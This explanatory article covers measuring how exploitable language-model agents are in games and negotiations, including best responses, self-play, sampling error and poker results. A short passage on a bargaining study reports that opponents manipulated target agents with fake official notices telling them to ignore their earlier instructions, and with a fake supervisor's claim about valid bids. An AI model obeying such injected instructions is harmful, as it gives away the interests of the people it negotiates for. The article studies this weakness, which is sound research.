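# Measuring how exploitable language agents are when they act in free text

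## Best responses, exploitability and language agents

Exploitability measures how much an agent loses to an opponent who plays specifically against it. The idea comes from game theory, and poker researchers use it to judge poker programs. Researchers now also apply it to language agents, which are language models that play games or negotiate by writing. Such an agent may haggle over a price or bluff about its dice, and an opponent may look for a habit that makes it give in.

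An agent's habit does more harm when many people use the same agent. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, points out that people who delegate decisions to one model may all inherit its biases, so an opponent who learns those biases from one copy could exploit them in the others.

### Strategies, payoffs and the value of a game

A game consists of players, the moves open to each of them, and rules that turn the moves into payoffs, one number per player. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a win gives +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The two players' payoffs always add up to zero, so it is a zero-sum game. Games whose payoffs add up to some other constant, such as dividing a fixed prize, become zero-sum if we subtract that constant from one player's payoff.

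A strategy is a complete rule for choosing moves, and it may involve chance. In a card game, it gives a probability to every legal move at every information state. An information state is everything a player knows at one decision point, which includes its own cards and the bets so far but not the other player's cards. Rock-paper-scissors has only one information state per player, so a strategy is three probabilities. Machine learning researchers usually call a strategy a "policy".

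Let u(p, q) be the average payoff to a player who uses strategy p against an opponent who uses q. A best response to p is a strategy that earns the most against p. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing alone.

In two-player zero-sum games, an equilibrium strategy also guarantees a player a certain average payoff, called the game value, v, no matter what the other player does. Every finite game of this kind has such strategies by the minimax theorem, which *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020) takes as its starting point. In rock-paper-scissors v is 0, and a player secures it by playing each move a third of the time. The value can also favor one player. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2026) put the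 value of phantom tic-tac-toe, in which neither player sees the other's marks, at about 0.67 for the player who moves first.

### Exploitability and NashConv

The exploitability of a strategy p is its shortfall from the game value when the opponent does its worst:

expl(p) = v − min_q u(p, q)

The last term is p's lowest average payoff against any opponent q. An equilibrium strategy has exploitability 0, the lowest possible value.

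Suppose an agent plays rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%. The table gives the opponent's payoff for each possible move, and then its average.

| Opponent always plays | Agent plays rock (50%) | Agent plays paper (25%) | Agent plays scissors (25%) | Opponent's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 | +0.25 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 | −0.25 |

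Always playing paper wins half the games and loses a quarter, for a gain of 0.25 per game. An opponent who mixes moves gets a weighted average of the payoffs in the three rows, which cannot exceed the highest of them, so paper is the best response. The agent's payoff against it is −0.25 and the game value is 0, so the exploitability is 0 − (−0.25) = 0.25 per game. Over a thousand games at a dollar each, the agent would lose about $250 on average.

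If an agent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, its exploitability is the largest of r − s, s − p and p − r. An agent that always plays rock scores 1, the maximum. The opponent in the example also scores 1, because it always plays paper and loses every game to scissors. A best response to one agent may do terribly against others.

NashConv is the corresponding measure for a pair of strategies. It adds up what each player could gain by switching to a best response while the other's strategy stays fixed. If the rock-heavy agent plays an opponent who mixes evenly, the agent can't gain by switching, because every strategy earns 0 against an even mix. The opponent could gain 0.25 by switching to paper, so NashConv is 0.25. The agent's weakness therefore appears as the opponent's missed gain. In a zero-sum game, the two gains add up to the sum of the two players' exploitabilities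 because the game value cancels out, so NashConv can be measured without first solving the game.

The meaning of "exploitability" varies slightly between papers. *Computing Approximate Equilibria in Sequential Adversarial Games by Exploitability Descent* (Lockhart, Lanctot and colleagues, 2019) applies the term to one player's strategy. The game library described in *OpenSpiel* (2019) defines it as NashConv divided by the number of players, which is the average shortfall per player. Halving a NashConv figure from a two-player game therefore makes it comparable with an exploitability figure.

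*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) lists NashConv values for some deliberately bad players of two-player Texas hold'em. The values are in units of the big blind, the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand. A player who folds every hand has a NashConv of 1.50, which is easy to check because the player loses the half-size forced bet in one seat and the full one in the other. A player who acts at random is much more exploitable, with a NashConv of 8.80.

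### How a language agent plays a game

A game's rules can only score moves, so an agent's free text has to be converted into one. *Reinforced Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein, 2025) describes how this works. The game describes the current situation in words, and a template turns that description into a prompt. The model generates a reply, sampling each word from the probabilities it assigns. A program called a parser then searches the reply for a legal move. If it finds one, the game applies the move, gives any reward and describes the new situation. Otherwise, the game uses a fallback, such as no move or a random one.

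Foster's experiments are the simplest case. The prompt lists both players' earnings for every combination of choices and tells the model to reason step by step and end with "Therefore, I choose X". Only the letter counts, and the opponent never sees the reasoning before it.

In a free-text game, the players can also send each other messages. In liar's dice, for example, each player rolls in secret, and the two take turns making ever higher claims about all the dice together, such as "two dice showing four", until one calls the other a liar. If they played by chat, an agent could add any message to its bid, such as a boast, a show of doubt or an offer to go easy next round. Only bids and challenges count under the rules, but the opponent reads the messages before its next move, and they become part of both players' information states. A strategy therefore covers what to say as well as what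 to bid.

The strategy is therefore a property of the whole system. The model's weights, the prompt template, the sampling randomness and the parser together determine the probability of each move, so changing any of them can change the exploitability. In one version of Foster's game, matching pennies, two players each pick one of two options. One player wins if the picks match and the other wins if they differ, and the winner receives twice what the loser does. The equilibrium is to pick each option half the time. Six models, reasoning before they answered, took the matching role, and their choices split close to half and half overall. This was because Foster had rotated the labels and the order of the options, and the models nearly always picked whichever option the prompt listed first. Gemma 4 did so in all 1,440 replies, and the three commercial models did so in 348 to 355 of 360.

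An opponent who knows the order beats such a model nearly every time, although to anyone else its choices look like fair coin flips. With prizes of $100 and $200, the value of the game is $150 to each player, but the predictable model gets $100, so its exploitability is $50 per game. Foster also gave the models a random-number tool. They then followed prescribed probabilities much more closely, but most remained exploitable in the game itself, because choosing the right probabilities is a separate skill from carrying them out.

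### Reinforcement learning and self-play

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and training makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. Dilkes and colleagues train a language model this way by having it play a group of games from the same starting position. They raise the probability of all the text the model wrote in games with above-average total reward and lower it for games below the average. The method is crude because it also penalises good moves in lost games, but a 3-billion-parameter model trained with it scored 50% higher than a 72-billion-parameter model on Frozen Lake, a puzzle about crossing a grid with holes in it. However, Rawat (2026) warns in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that reinforcement learning algorithms can settle on poor policies without any sign that something went wrong.

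In self-play, a learner trains by playing against a copy or an earlier version of itself. This gives it unlimited practice at roughly the right level without human opponents, and much of the best game-playing software learned this way. Researchers now train language models with self-play too. *SPIRAL* (2025) describes one such system, which learns from zero-sum games.

In two-player zero-sum games there is a real reason to expect self-play to produce a hard-to-exploit strategy. It rests on regret, the amount by which the best single strategy, picked with hindsight, would have beaten what the learner actually did. Suppose both learners push their average regret per game down to a small number ε. Let P and Q be the averages of the strategies they used along the way, and A the average payoff to player one. Player one's low regret means that A is at least max_p u(p, Q) − ε. Player two's low regret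 means that A is at most min_q u(P, q) + ε. Together these give

max_p u(p, Q) − min_q u(P, q) ≤ 2ε

and the left-hand side is the NashConv of the averaged pair. As regret goes to zero, the averages approach an equilibrium. The zero-sum assumption does its work in the second inequality, which treats player two's loss as player one's gain.

The guarantee applies to the players' average strategies, not to the latest version of the agent, which is the one people usually keep. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) works through matching pennies with payoffs of +1 and −1, where each player keeps best-responding to the record of the other's past moves. After 20,000 rounds the first player has chosen heads 50.25% of the time, close to the equilibrium. But in each round that player is committed to one move, with an exploitability of 1. In a rock-paper-scissors run with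 a smoother learning rule, the strategies drift away from the even mix, and after 2,000 steps one player's probability of rock has gone from 40% to 13.8%. An engineer watching the win rate would not notice the drift, because the two players' strategies rotate together and neither player pulls ahead. In theory, the fix is to keep all the old versions and draw one at random before each game.

Game theorists seem to disagree about when self-play converges. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview, says that it provably converges in games where both players see everything, such as chess, but may cycle in games like poker. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) gives an example where it cycles even when both players see everything. The example depends on a player whose best responses are careless in positions that the current opponent never reaches. Self-play leaves such weaknesses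 in positions that the training partner has no reason to reach, and they hurt the player once the opponent changes strategy and reaches them.

Ordinary self-play has worked better in practice than theory suggests. Rudolph and colleagues ran more than 7,000 training runs on five games of hidden information, all small enough to compute exploitability exactly. More elaborate game-theoretic algorithms did not outperform carefully tuned self-play. The researchers suspect that earlier studies had tuned the ordinary methods badly, in part by giving the agent too little incentive to keep its play random. But all five games have fixed lists of moves, so these results don't show that self-play would work as well for an agent whose moves are sentences.

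Outside two-player zero-sum games, even the averages lose their guarantee. MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, use a game in which two players each choose a or b and earn 1 if they choose alike, 0 otherwise. One agent learns through self-play always to choose a, another learns always to choose b, and each has reached a perfect equilibrium with its own copy. When these two agents play each other, they earn nothing. The paper also cites a bigger example from Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of alliances, in which an agent called DORA did well against copies of itself and poorly against human-like players. Most dealings between people are closer to these cases than to rock-paper-scissors, and in mixed-motive games, where interests partly agree, exploitability needs a new definition.

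### Average results, worst cases and exploiting others

Being "good at" a game can mean having a high average win rate, performing well in the worst case, or exploiting weak opponents. An agent can do well on any one of these and badly on another.

An agent's average score depends on its opponents, and so do ratings computed from such averages. Suppose the rock-heavy agent plays two opponents who always throw scissors and one who always throws paper. It earns 0.25 per game against each scissors player and loses 0.25 per game against the paper player, for an average of about 0.08. An agent that mixes evenly averages 0 against the same opponents. The rock-heavy agent therefore ranks higher, despite having the worse worst case, but it would rank lower if the organisers replaced both scissors players with paper players. Neither agent is good at exploiting its opponents, since a player who noticed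 their habits would earn 1 in every game.

In larger games too, an agent can lose far more to a best response than to a strong fixed opponent. Timbers and colleagues trained an agent by a standard reinforcement learning method on Leduc poker, a simplified poker game with few cards, and then played it against a near-equilibrium program. The agent lost 0.72 per game. A best response would have won about 2.39 per game against it, averaged over the two seats, which made the agent slightly more exploitable than a player choosing at random. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns more generally that tests against a fixed set of opponents can reward brittle agents that have learned those opponents' flaws but remain exploitable themselves.

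Exploitability can also fail to distinguish strong agents from weak ones. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play with a program that always resigns. A perfect opponent beats both every time, so both are maximally exploitable, even though the first is a much better player. They suggest also measuring how much training an opponent needs to find the weakness.

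Exploiting an opponent requires departing from equilibrium, because an equilibrium strategy is built to be safe against everyone and doesn't adapt to the current opponent. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) presents a poker-playing network, not a language model, that reads the record of earlier hands against the same opponent. The network trained against past versions of itself and a collection of hand-written weak players. In Leduc poker it won roughly 1.0 big blind per hand from the weak players, against 0.5 for a version trained by self-play alone. In the even smaller Kuhn poker, the figures were 0.38 and 0.03. It did about as well against weak players that were absent from its training.

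The network was also competitive with equilibrium opponents, but this is only limited evidence that it is hard to exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, every strategy breaks even on average against an equilibrium player, including that of the rock-heavy agent. In poker, an equilibrium player profits from blunders such as folding the best possible hand, but gains nothing when someone bluffs too often with hands where bluffing and folding are equally good against it. To exploit that mistake, a player has to depart from equilibrium play.

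## Why an exact best response is out of reach in free text

### How a program finds an exact best response

To compute exploitability exactly, a program has to find the best response among all possible opponents, and for that it needs the full strategy of the agent under test (the target agent). *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) describes the standard method. The program goes through the game tree, which branches at every move and random event, and works out how much an opponent could earn from each point onward.

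Take a small bluffing game. Each player puts $1 in the pot, and the target draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low. The opponent can't see it. The target can either give up its dollar or bet another one. If it bets, the opponent can fold and lose $1, or call. After a call, the target wins $2 with the high card and loses $2 with the low one. Suppose the target always bets with the high card and bluffs 60% of the time with the low card. The program finds the best response in four steps:

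1. It weights each hidden state by how likely the target was to reach it. The target holds the high card and bets in 50% of games, and it holds the low card and bets in 30%.
2. It works out what each reply to a bet earns. Calling earns −2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = −$0.40, and folding earns −1 × 0.8 = −$0.80.
3. It picks the better reply, which is to call.
4. It adds the rest of the tree. The target gives up in the other 20% of games, which earns the opponent $0.20, so the total is −$0.20.

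The target therefore wins $0.20 per game even against the opponent that exploits it most. An ideal player would bluff a third of the time and win at least $0.33, so the target's exploitability is about $0.13. In a larger game with many such decisions in a row, the program starts from the ends of the game and carries the values back to the beginning.

### The number of possible messages

If the opponent can send a message before the target decides whether to bet, every possible message adds a branch to the tree. Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens is typical. With that vocabulary, there are 50,000^30, or about 10^141, messages of exactly 30 tokens, which is one or two sentences, compared with 936 information states in all of Leduc poker. An exchange of two 30-token messages can go in about 10^282 ways, far more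 than the roughly 10^170 positions in Go where a player must decide.

Most of these messages are gibberish, but too many would remain if we left those out. If only ten tokens made sense at each position, there would still be 10^30 messages. Johanson and colleagues estimate that visiting every state of two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has 9.17 × 10^17 states, would take ten years at three billion states per second. At that speed, 10^30 messages would take about ten trillion years. Leaving out gibberish would also make the answer inexact, because an opponent can send it and the target may respond badly.

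Johanson and colleagues cut the poker computation to 76 processor-days, partly by examining only one deal from each group of deals that differ only in their suits. Rudolph and colleagues used a representation about a thousand times smaller than the game tree, which let them handle games with up to 27 million information states. The same thousandfold reduction would only bring 10^141 down to 10^138.

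Johanson and colleagues could use the fact that suits are interchangeable, but researchers working with text would have to know which messages are interchangeable. Two paraphrases may mean the same to a person and still get different replies from the target. Researchers can group messages by meaning and solve the smaller game, but the answer is then exact only for that smaller game. In *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game*, which studies a party game where players talk to find out who is secretly a werewolf, Xu, Gu and colleagues (2025) warn that an agent that has mastered a limited set of messages may be easy to exploit with a message outside it.

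Limiting the target's memory doesn't make an exact best response feasible to compute either. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) proves that if a player remembers only the last few rounds of a repeated game, some best response to that player also depends only on those rounds. This makes the search much smaller when a round consists of two button presses. But if the target remembers even one 30-token message, it still has 10^141 possible memories.

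### Sampling the target's replies

The program also needs the target's probabilities for step 1. Researchers can get these from a poker program by querying it. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) does this for all 1,326 possible two-card hands after every move. With a language agent, researchers would have to rerun it with each possible hand in its prompt and measure how likely it would be to write the message it actually wrote.

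If researchers have the model's weights and the agent writes its message straight away, they can calculate the message's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. If the agent reasons first, they would have to add up the message's probability across every line of reasoning that could lead to it. If they can see only the replies, they have to estimate the probability by counting how often each reply occurs, but a given 30-token sentence may never come up twice.

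It is easier to estimate how often the target makes a particular move, such as a bet. Timbers and colleagues suggest querying an agent repeatedly when it returns moves without probabilities. However, estimating a bluffing rate near 60% to within two percentage points takes about 2,300 replies, and those replies cover only one hand after one message.

An estimate for one message may not hold for a slightly different one. Foster's models picked whichever option came first in the prompt. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) describes an "action-letter bias", in which the letter that labels a move affects whether a model chooses its best response. It is therefore unsafe for a search to rely on similar messages having similar effects.

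Even the payoffs at the ends of the tree can be uncertain, because they depend on the parser. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, had pairs of agents divide two goods by chatting. A faulty parser found agreements in 70% of the negotiations with one model, and a corrected parser found them in 90% of a new run of 30. They then read the three remaining failures and found that two were real agreements. In one, the agent had written "ACCEPT" on the same line as the split, but the parser expected it on its own line. An opponent search that relies on such a parser may end up exploiting the parser's mistakes instead of the agent's.

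### What a limited search can prove

Since nobody can check every opponent, researchers search a smaller class of them, C. This might contain the prompts they can try, or the strategies that a particular network can learn. Recall that u(p, q) is the target's average payoff with strategy p against opponent q, and that v is the game value. Then

v − min_{q in C} u(p, q) ≤ v − min_q u(p, q) = expl(p)

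The inequality holds because no opponent in C can hurt the target more than the worst opponent overall. Any gain the search finds is therefore at most the true exploitability, apart from sampling error. A large gain shows that the target is weak, but a small gain may only mean that the search failed to find an opponent that exploits it.

Adding chat to a two-player zero-sum game doesn't change its value v, because each player can ignore the messages and play the old equilibrium strategy, which guarantees the same payoff as before. Researchers can therefore use the value of the game without chat.

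Lisý and Bowling show that a search over too few actions can miss an exploit entirely. Their target always calls in no-limit Texas hold'em, and each player has 200 big blinds. A best response waits until all the cards are out and then bets everything if it is more likely than not to win. It makes this bet in half of all hands and wins three quarters of them, for an average profit of 200 × ½ × (¾ − ¼) = 50 big blinds per hand. A search that considers only folding and calling finds a gain of 0, because neither action exploits a player who always calls. When the researchers added larger bets, the search found a gain of 34 big blinds per hand, which rose to 49 when they also made it wait until the third round of betting.

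The last improvement came from making the search wait, which helped even though it left fewer strategies available, because the search looked only one move ahead and otherwise bet too early. This is consistent with the inequality, which concerns the best opponent in a class, because a search may not find that opponent. A limited search can therefore fall short either because its class leaves out the best response or because it overlooks good strategies within the class.

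The same thing happens with much stronger targets. Timbers and colleagues trained an opponent against their versions of AlphaZero, a Go program that learned by self-play, and it won roughly 20% of games against one version and 40% against another. When they instead began training against a weakened AlphaZero and gradually increased its strength, the opponent's win rate rose to about 90%, which showed that the earlier results had underestimated how exploitable AlphaZero was.

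An exploitability estimate that falls during training is also hard to interpret. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes Solly, an agent that learned a three-player version of the bluffing game Liar's Poker by self-play. Trained opponents earned about 1 unit per round against an early version of Solly but only about 0.25 against later ones. Solly probably became harder to exploit, but we would see the same drop if its weaknesses had only become harder to find.

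### What researchers should report

A measured gain is hard to interpret without knowing how researchers searched for it. *Profit is the Red Team* (Wang, Politi and colleagues, 2026) reports most of these details. In its bargaining game, two agents have up to ten turns to split 100 points and can send any message alongside their formal offers. If they make a deal, each agent gets its share minus 30, and otherwise both get 0. Wang and colleagues searched for prompts that helped one model earn more from another. The game isn't zero-sum, but the lower-bound argument still applies to the most that an opponent can earn.

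| What to report | Why it matters | Wang and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent class | Opponents outside it may do better | One model, GPT-5.2, with varying prompts |
| Search budget | A short search can miss weaknesses | Five rounds, with at most about 60 new prompts |
| Access to the target | An opponent with more information can find more | The search used final payoffs only |
| Games for the final score | The search favors lucky opponents | 20 new games |

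The final games need to be new because the best candidate in a search is partly lucky. Suppose researchers test 100 messages in 20 games each, where every game ends in +1 or −1, and none of the messages has any effect. The best of them will appear to earn about 0.5 per game. When Rudolph and colleagues compared training methods, they tried 50 settings for each method and guarded against this by running the best five again with new random seeds.

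Lisý and Bowling point out that if an opponent samples the target's likely replies before it moves, the target's actual reply has to be a fresh sample. Otherwise, the opponent knows the reply in advance, and its winnings are no longer a lower bound on exploitability.

Exact exploitability assumes an opponent with access to the whole strategy. The least exploitable poker program that Johanson and colleagues tested would lose 0.135 big blinds per hand to a best response, more than 2.5 times what a strong professional aims to win. They thought an opponent who didn't know the program's strategy beforehand was unlikely to win that much.

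Researchers should also identify the exact target, including its prompt and parser, and explain how they score replies that the parser can't read. Wang and colleagues leave out games with such replies, so their figures don't include any losses from them.

### Limits written into code

An upper bound on exploitability has to hold against every opponent, including those nobody has tried. A limit in the agent's code can guarantee such a bound. In the bargaining game, a deal that gives an agent less than 30 points is worse for it than no deal. If the agent's code refuses all such deals, its payoff can't fall below 0, whatever the opponent writes, because the code checks only the number in the offer. In a zero-sum game, an agent that can never average less than m has an exploitability of at most v − m.

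Wang and colleagues' targets had no such limit. GPT-OSS-120B lost 25 points per game on average, so it typically accepted 5 points out of 100. GPT-5.2 lost 13.1 on average, and its opponent gained 39.1. Every deal leaves the two sides with a combined 40 points after costs, so these averages imply that about 13 of the 20 games ended in a deal and that GPT-5.2 lost about 20 points in each deal.

*Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) includes a rule-based negotiator with this kind of protection. It first demands a price close to its goal, then lowers its demand as its turns run out. On its last turn, it accepts any offer that clears a fixed minimum. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) instead puts a similar limit in the prompt, telling a buyer never to accept a price above its maximum. A model may follow that instruction reliably, but this has to be tested. Some opponents in Wang and colleagues' study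 won by sending fake official notices telling the target to ignore its earlier instructions.

Code also guarantees only what its rules cover. Albayaydh and Zhao placed a program between two agents to check each message before delivery. Their bargaining rules cover matters such as turn order, deadlines and whether the shares add up, but none compares an offer with the value of no deal. The program can therefore block an invalid offer but still deliver a valid one that is much worse than no deal.

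A minimum price doesn't stop an opponent from pushing the agent down to that minimum. In the bargaining game, a minimum of 30 points would cut the opponent's maximum profit from 65 points, which opponents reached against GPT-OSS-120B, to 40. But an agent that always settles for exactly 30 points makes no profit, while an even split would give it 20.

The limit is even less useful in Wang and colleagues' auction, where two agents each value an item at 30 and the higher bidder pays its own bid. One opponent posed as a supervisor and claimed that bids above 3 were invalid. Opponents earned 29.15 points on average against GPT-OSS-120B, almost the item's full value. The target lost the auction and ended with 0, so a rule against negative payoffs would never have applied.

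Other terms of a deal, such as the delivery date or the warranty, need their own limits. The minimum must also come from a source that the opponent can't influence. If the agent calculates the minimum from the opponent's description of the goods, a false description can lower it.

A poker program that folds every hand still loses its blinds, so it has a known exploitability of 0.75 big blinds per hand. Lisý and Bowling found that every competition program they tested was far more exploitable and could lose several big blinds per hand. The folding program limits its worst-case loss by giving up any chance of winning.

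Researchers can bound an agent's exploitability more tightly if the chat has no effect on its moves. In liar's dice, a separate program could choose the bids using only the agent's own dice and the earlier bids, while a language model that can't see the dice writes the messages. The opponent's messages then can't influence the bids, and the agent's messages can't give its dice away. The agent is therefore exactly as exploitable as the bidding program is in the game without chat. Researchers can compute that exploitability exactly if the game is small enough. This wouldn't work for most negotiations, because an agent has to read the other side's messages to find out what that side wants.

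## Exact exploitability in small games

If a game has a fixed list of moves and few enough information states, researchers can measure a language agent's exploitability without searching for an opponent. They prompt the agent with each information state many times and record how often it makes each move. A program can then compute the exact best response to the resulting table of probabilities.

### Tabulating an agent in Kuhn poker

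Kuhn poker is small enough to work through by hand. The deck is a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put in one chip and get one card. The first player can check or bet one more chip. If the first player bets, the second calls or folds. If the first player checks, the second can check, which ends the hand, or bet, in which case the first player calls or folds. The higher card wins unless someone folds. Each player can face two betting situations with each of the three cards, so the game has 12 information states.

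Suppose a model plays first, and its replies give this table:

| Card | Bets at the start | Calls a bet after checking |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | 0% | 0% |
| Queen | 0% | 50% |
| King | 100% | Never arises |

If the model bets, it has the king, so the opponent folds and loses 1 chip. If it checks, it has the jack or the queen. An opponent with the king then bets, and wins 1 chip from the jack and 1.5 on average from the queen. An opponent with the queen wins 1 chip from the jack. An opponent with the jack knows that the model has the queen. Checking would lose 1 chip, but a bluff wins 1 chip half the time and loses 2 the other half, so the opponent bluffs and loses only 0.5 on average. Over the six possible deals, the opponent earns 1 + 1.5 + 1 − 0.5 − 1 − 1 = 1 chip, or 1/6 of a chip per hand.

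Even a perfect first player loses 1/18 of a chip per hand, so the model's exploitability is 1/6 − 1/18 = 1/9, or about 0.11 chips per hand. Murgoci and colleagues list the equilibrium strategies for Kuhn poker. One of them differs from the table only in that the player bluffs with the jack a third of the time and calls with the queen two thirds of the time.

A program can also find the best response by brute force. With six information states and two moves at each, a player has only 2^6 = 64 deterministic strategies, and one of them is always a best response. Rawat computes exploitability this way. The same simulation includes an algorithm that computed best responses incorrectly, treating the other player's possible cards as equally likely regardless of the betting, and its exploitability stalled at 0.33.

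The same mistake would spoil the measurement above. An opponent with the queen would call the model's bets as though the model were as likely to have the jack as the king. The program would calculate that the model wins 1/12 of a chip per hand. No strategy can average more than the game value against a true best response, so a negative exploitability indicates a bug or sampling error.

### How many replies the table needs

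With 100 replies per information state, an estimated probability near 50% has a standard error of five percentage points. The table below shows what that precision requires, with word counts estimated from the opening prompts in *Instrumenting Failure* (2026), which scores language models at every decision in five small games.

| Game | Information states | Replies | Words of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
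| Kuhn poker | 12 | 1,200 | 280,000 |
| Leduc poker | 936 | 93,600 | 26 million |
| Liar's dice, one six-sided die each | 24,576 | 2.5 million | 750 million |

If researchers have the model's weights and the agent answers without reasoning first, one query per state is enough.

Computing the best response takes little time. The game library OpenSpiel takes 5 seconds for this version of liar's dice, and exp-a-spiel, a package from Rudolph and colleagues, takes 0.04 seconds. With two five-sided dice each, OpenSpiel ran out of memory on a machine with 256 GB, while exp-a-spiel finished in 11 seconds. But that game has 15.7 million information states, so tabulating a language agent's policy would take about 1.6 billion replies.

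### Sampling error can look like a weakness

The observed frequencies differ a little from the agent's real probabilities, and a best response exploits the differences. Suppose a model plays rock-paper-scissors perfectly, choosing each move with probability 1/3. Researchers sample 30 replies and get 12 rocks, 10 papers and 8 scissors. Against those replies, an opponent who always plays paper wins 12 games and loses 8, for a gain of 4/30, or about 0.13 per game, even though the expected gain against the model's real probabilities is 0.

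This much imbalance is normal in a sample. In almost any sample, one move appears more often than the others, and the program picks the response that beats it. For a perfect player sampled n times, the apparent exploitability averages about 0.85/√n, which is 0.15 with 30 replies and 0.05 with 300. Getting it down to 0.01 takes about 7,200 replies.

The remedy is to choose the response using one half of the replies and score it on the other. Suppose the first 15 replies contain 7 rocks, 5 papers and 3 scissors, and the other 15 contain 5 of each. Paper is the best response to the first half, earning 0.27 per game there. Against the second half it earns 0, which is the correct value. Researchers can then swap the halves and average the two scores.

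The score is still noisy, with a standard error of about 0.21 for 15 replies. A perfect player's score can therefore be well above or below zero, but it averages zero. An exploitable player's score tends to be slightly too low, because the first half sometimes suggests the wrong response. The score is therefore a lower bound on average, like the results of the limited searches in the previous section.

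In poker, researchers can build two tables of the model's action frequencies from independent samples, compute the best response to one, and calculate its payoff against the other. Without this step, sampling error would make a perfect first player in Kuhn poker, sampled 100 times per state, appear exploitable by about 0.02 chips per hand. That is small compared with 0.11 for the model that never bluffs, but in Leduc poker or liar's dice the best response can exploit such errors at hundreds or thousands of states.

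Collecting more replies doesn't help if the software records them wrongly. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, re-examined 1,855 of their own games between seven models. They had capped each reply at 1,024 tokens, and some models used all of them on hidden reasoning and returned nothing. When that happened, the parser filled in a default move without reporting it. In a bluffing game, Kimi K2 returned 1,274 empty replies out of 1,280, so the study had measured the parser's default strategy almost entirely. In an auction, the default bid happened to be the equilibrium bid, so a model that rarely gave a usable answer looked like an ideal player.

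### Results in matrix games and auctions

In a matrix game, two players move once, at the same time, and a grid lists the payoffs. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on unnamed zero-sum games with random payoffs. The model had to give a probability for every move of both players. The researchers computed NashConv exactly and divided it by twice the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs. They counted a success if the best of four answers scored below 0.10. This is a loose standard, since two players who both choose heads 60% of the time in matching pennies score exactly 0.10.

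| Strategy | 2×2 games | 3×3 games | 5×5 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without extra training | 34% | 18% | 2% |
| Equal probability for every move | 18% | 4% | 4% |
| Single move with the best worst case | 72% | 74% | 28% |
| Model trained on solved 2×2 and 3×3 games | 100% | 97% | 61% |

The model answered textbook games perfectly but did worse on the random grids than a simple rule that never randomises. Adding three solved examples to the prompt cut its success rate on 2×2 games from 34% to 10%. Nie and colleagues conclude that it was recalling the textbook games rather than calculating their solutions.

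Counting the best of four answers makes a model look less exploitable than it is. When only the first answer counts, the trained model's success on 5×5 games falls from 61% to 33%.

The result applies to a small model that had to answer in a strict format. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, gave a usable answer only 8% of the time in that format, which is weak evidence about its reasoning. A program can solve a 5×5 game almost instantly, and language models can write such programs. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite the code of equilibrium-finding algorithms. One of the resulting algorithms had the lowest exploitability of those compared in 15 of 18 games. An agent that can run code may therefore be much harder to exploit than the same model answering directly.

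Kempinski, Gemp and colleagues (*Game of Thoughts*, 2025) sampled moves from Llama-2-70B, a 2023 model, and turned their frequencies into a strategy. One of their games was Colonel Blotto, in which two players secretly divide their troops among battlefields and whoever wins more battlefields wins. The model spread its choices over all 45 possible divisions but favoured weak ones. Its two most frequent choices each left two of the three battlefields empty, so they could never win.

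The measured exploitability was low, although the paper's abstract calls such strategies "easily exploitable". The model's choices were close to random, so an opponent couldn't prepare for any particular one.

The researchers then had the model revise its strategy over several rounds, using simulated games to pick the best of its suggestions. When the model responded only to the previous round's strategy, its strategies cycled every three rounds and its exploitability reached 1, meaning that some opponent would win every game. When it responded to a mixture of all earlier rounds, its exploitability fell to 0.22.

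They also tested an all-pay auction, in which two players bid for a $16 prize and both pay their bids, but only the higher bidder wins. The game isn't zero-sum, so exploitability here means how much a player could gain by switching strategy while the other player's strategy stays the same. The two methods above ended with an exploitability of about 0.64 and 0.63. A third method, which computes an equilibrium among the strategies found so far, reached 0.059.

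*Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?* covers auctions, markets and public goods games with known equilibria. It reports that language models concede too much and are vulnerable to anchoring, where an opening offer pulls later offers toward it. Some of its tests compare the models' results with the equilibrium, but departing from equilibrium isn't always a weakness. In a public goods game, players pay into a fund that benefits everyone. The equilibrium is typically to pay nothing, but everyone can earn more if the whole group pays in. The paper's tests against adversarial opponents provide more direct evidence of exploitability.

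### Results in poker

*Skill Issue* (2026) tabulates how often small models bet, call and fold in Kuhn poker when the prompt is in different languages. It doesn't convert the rates into exploitability, but the loss from some mistakes is easy to calculate. Ministral-3-3B folded the king to a bet between 10.4% and 23.7% of the time, depending on the language. The king can't lose, so each of these folds turns a win of 2 chips into a loss of 1. The second player has the king in a third of hands, so against an opponent who always bets, this mistake alone loses between 0.10 and 0.24 chips per hand, roughly two to four times what a perfect first player loses.

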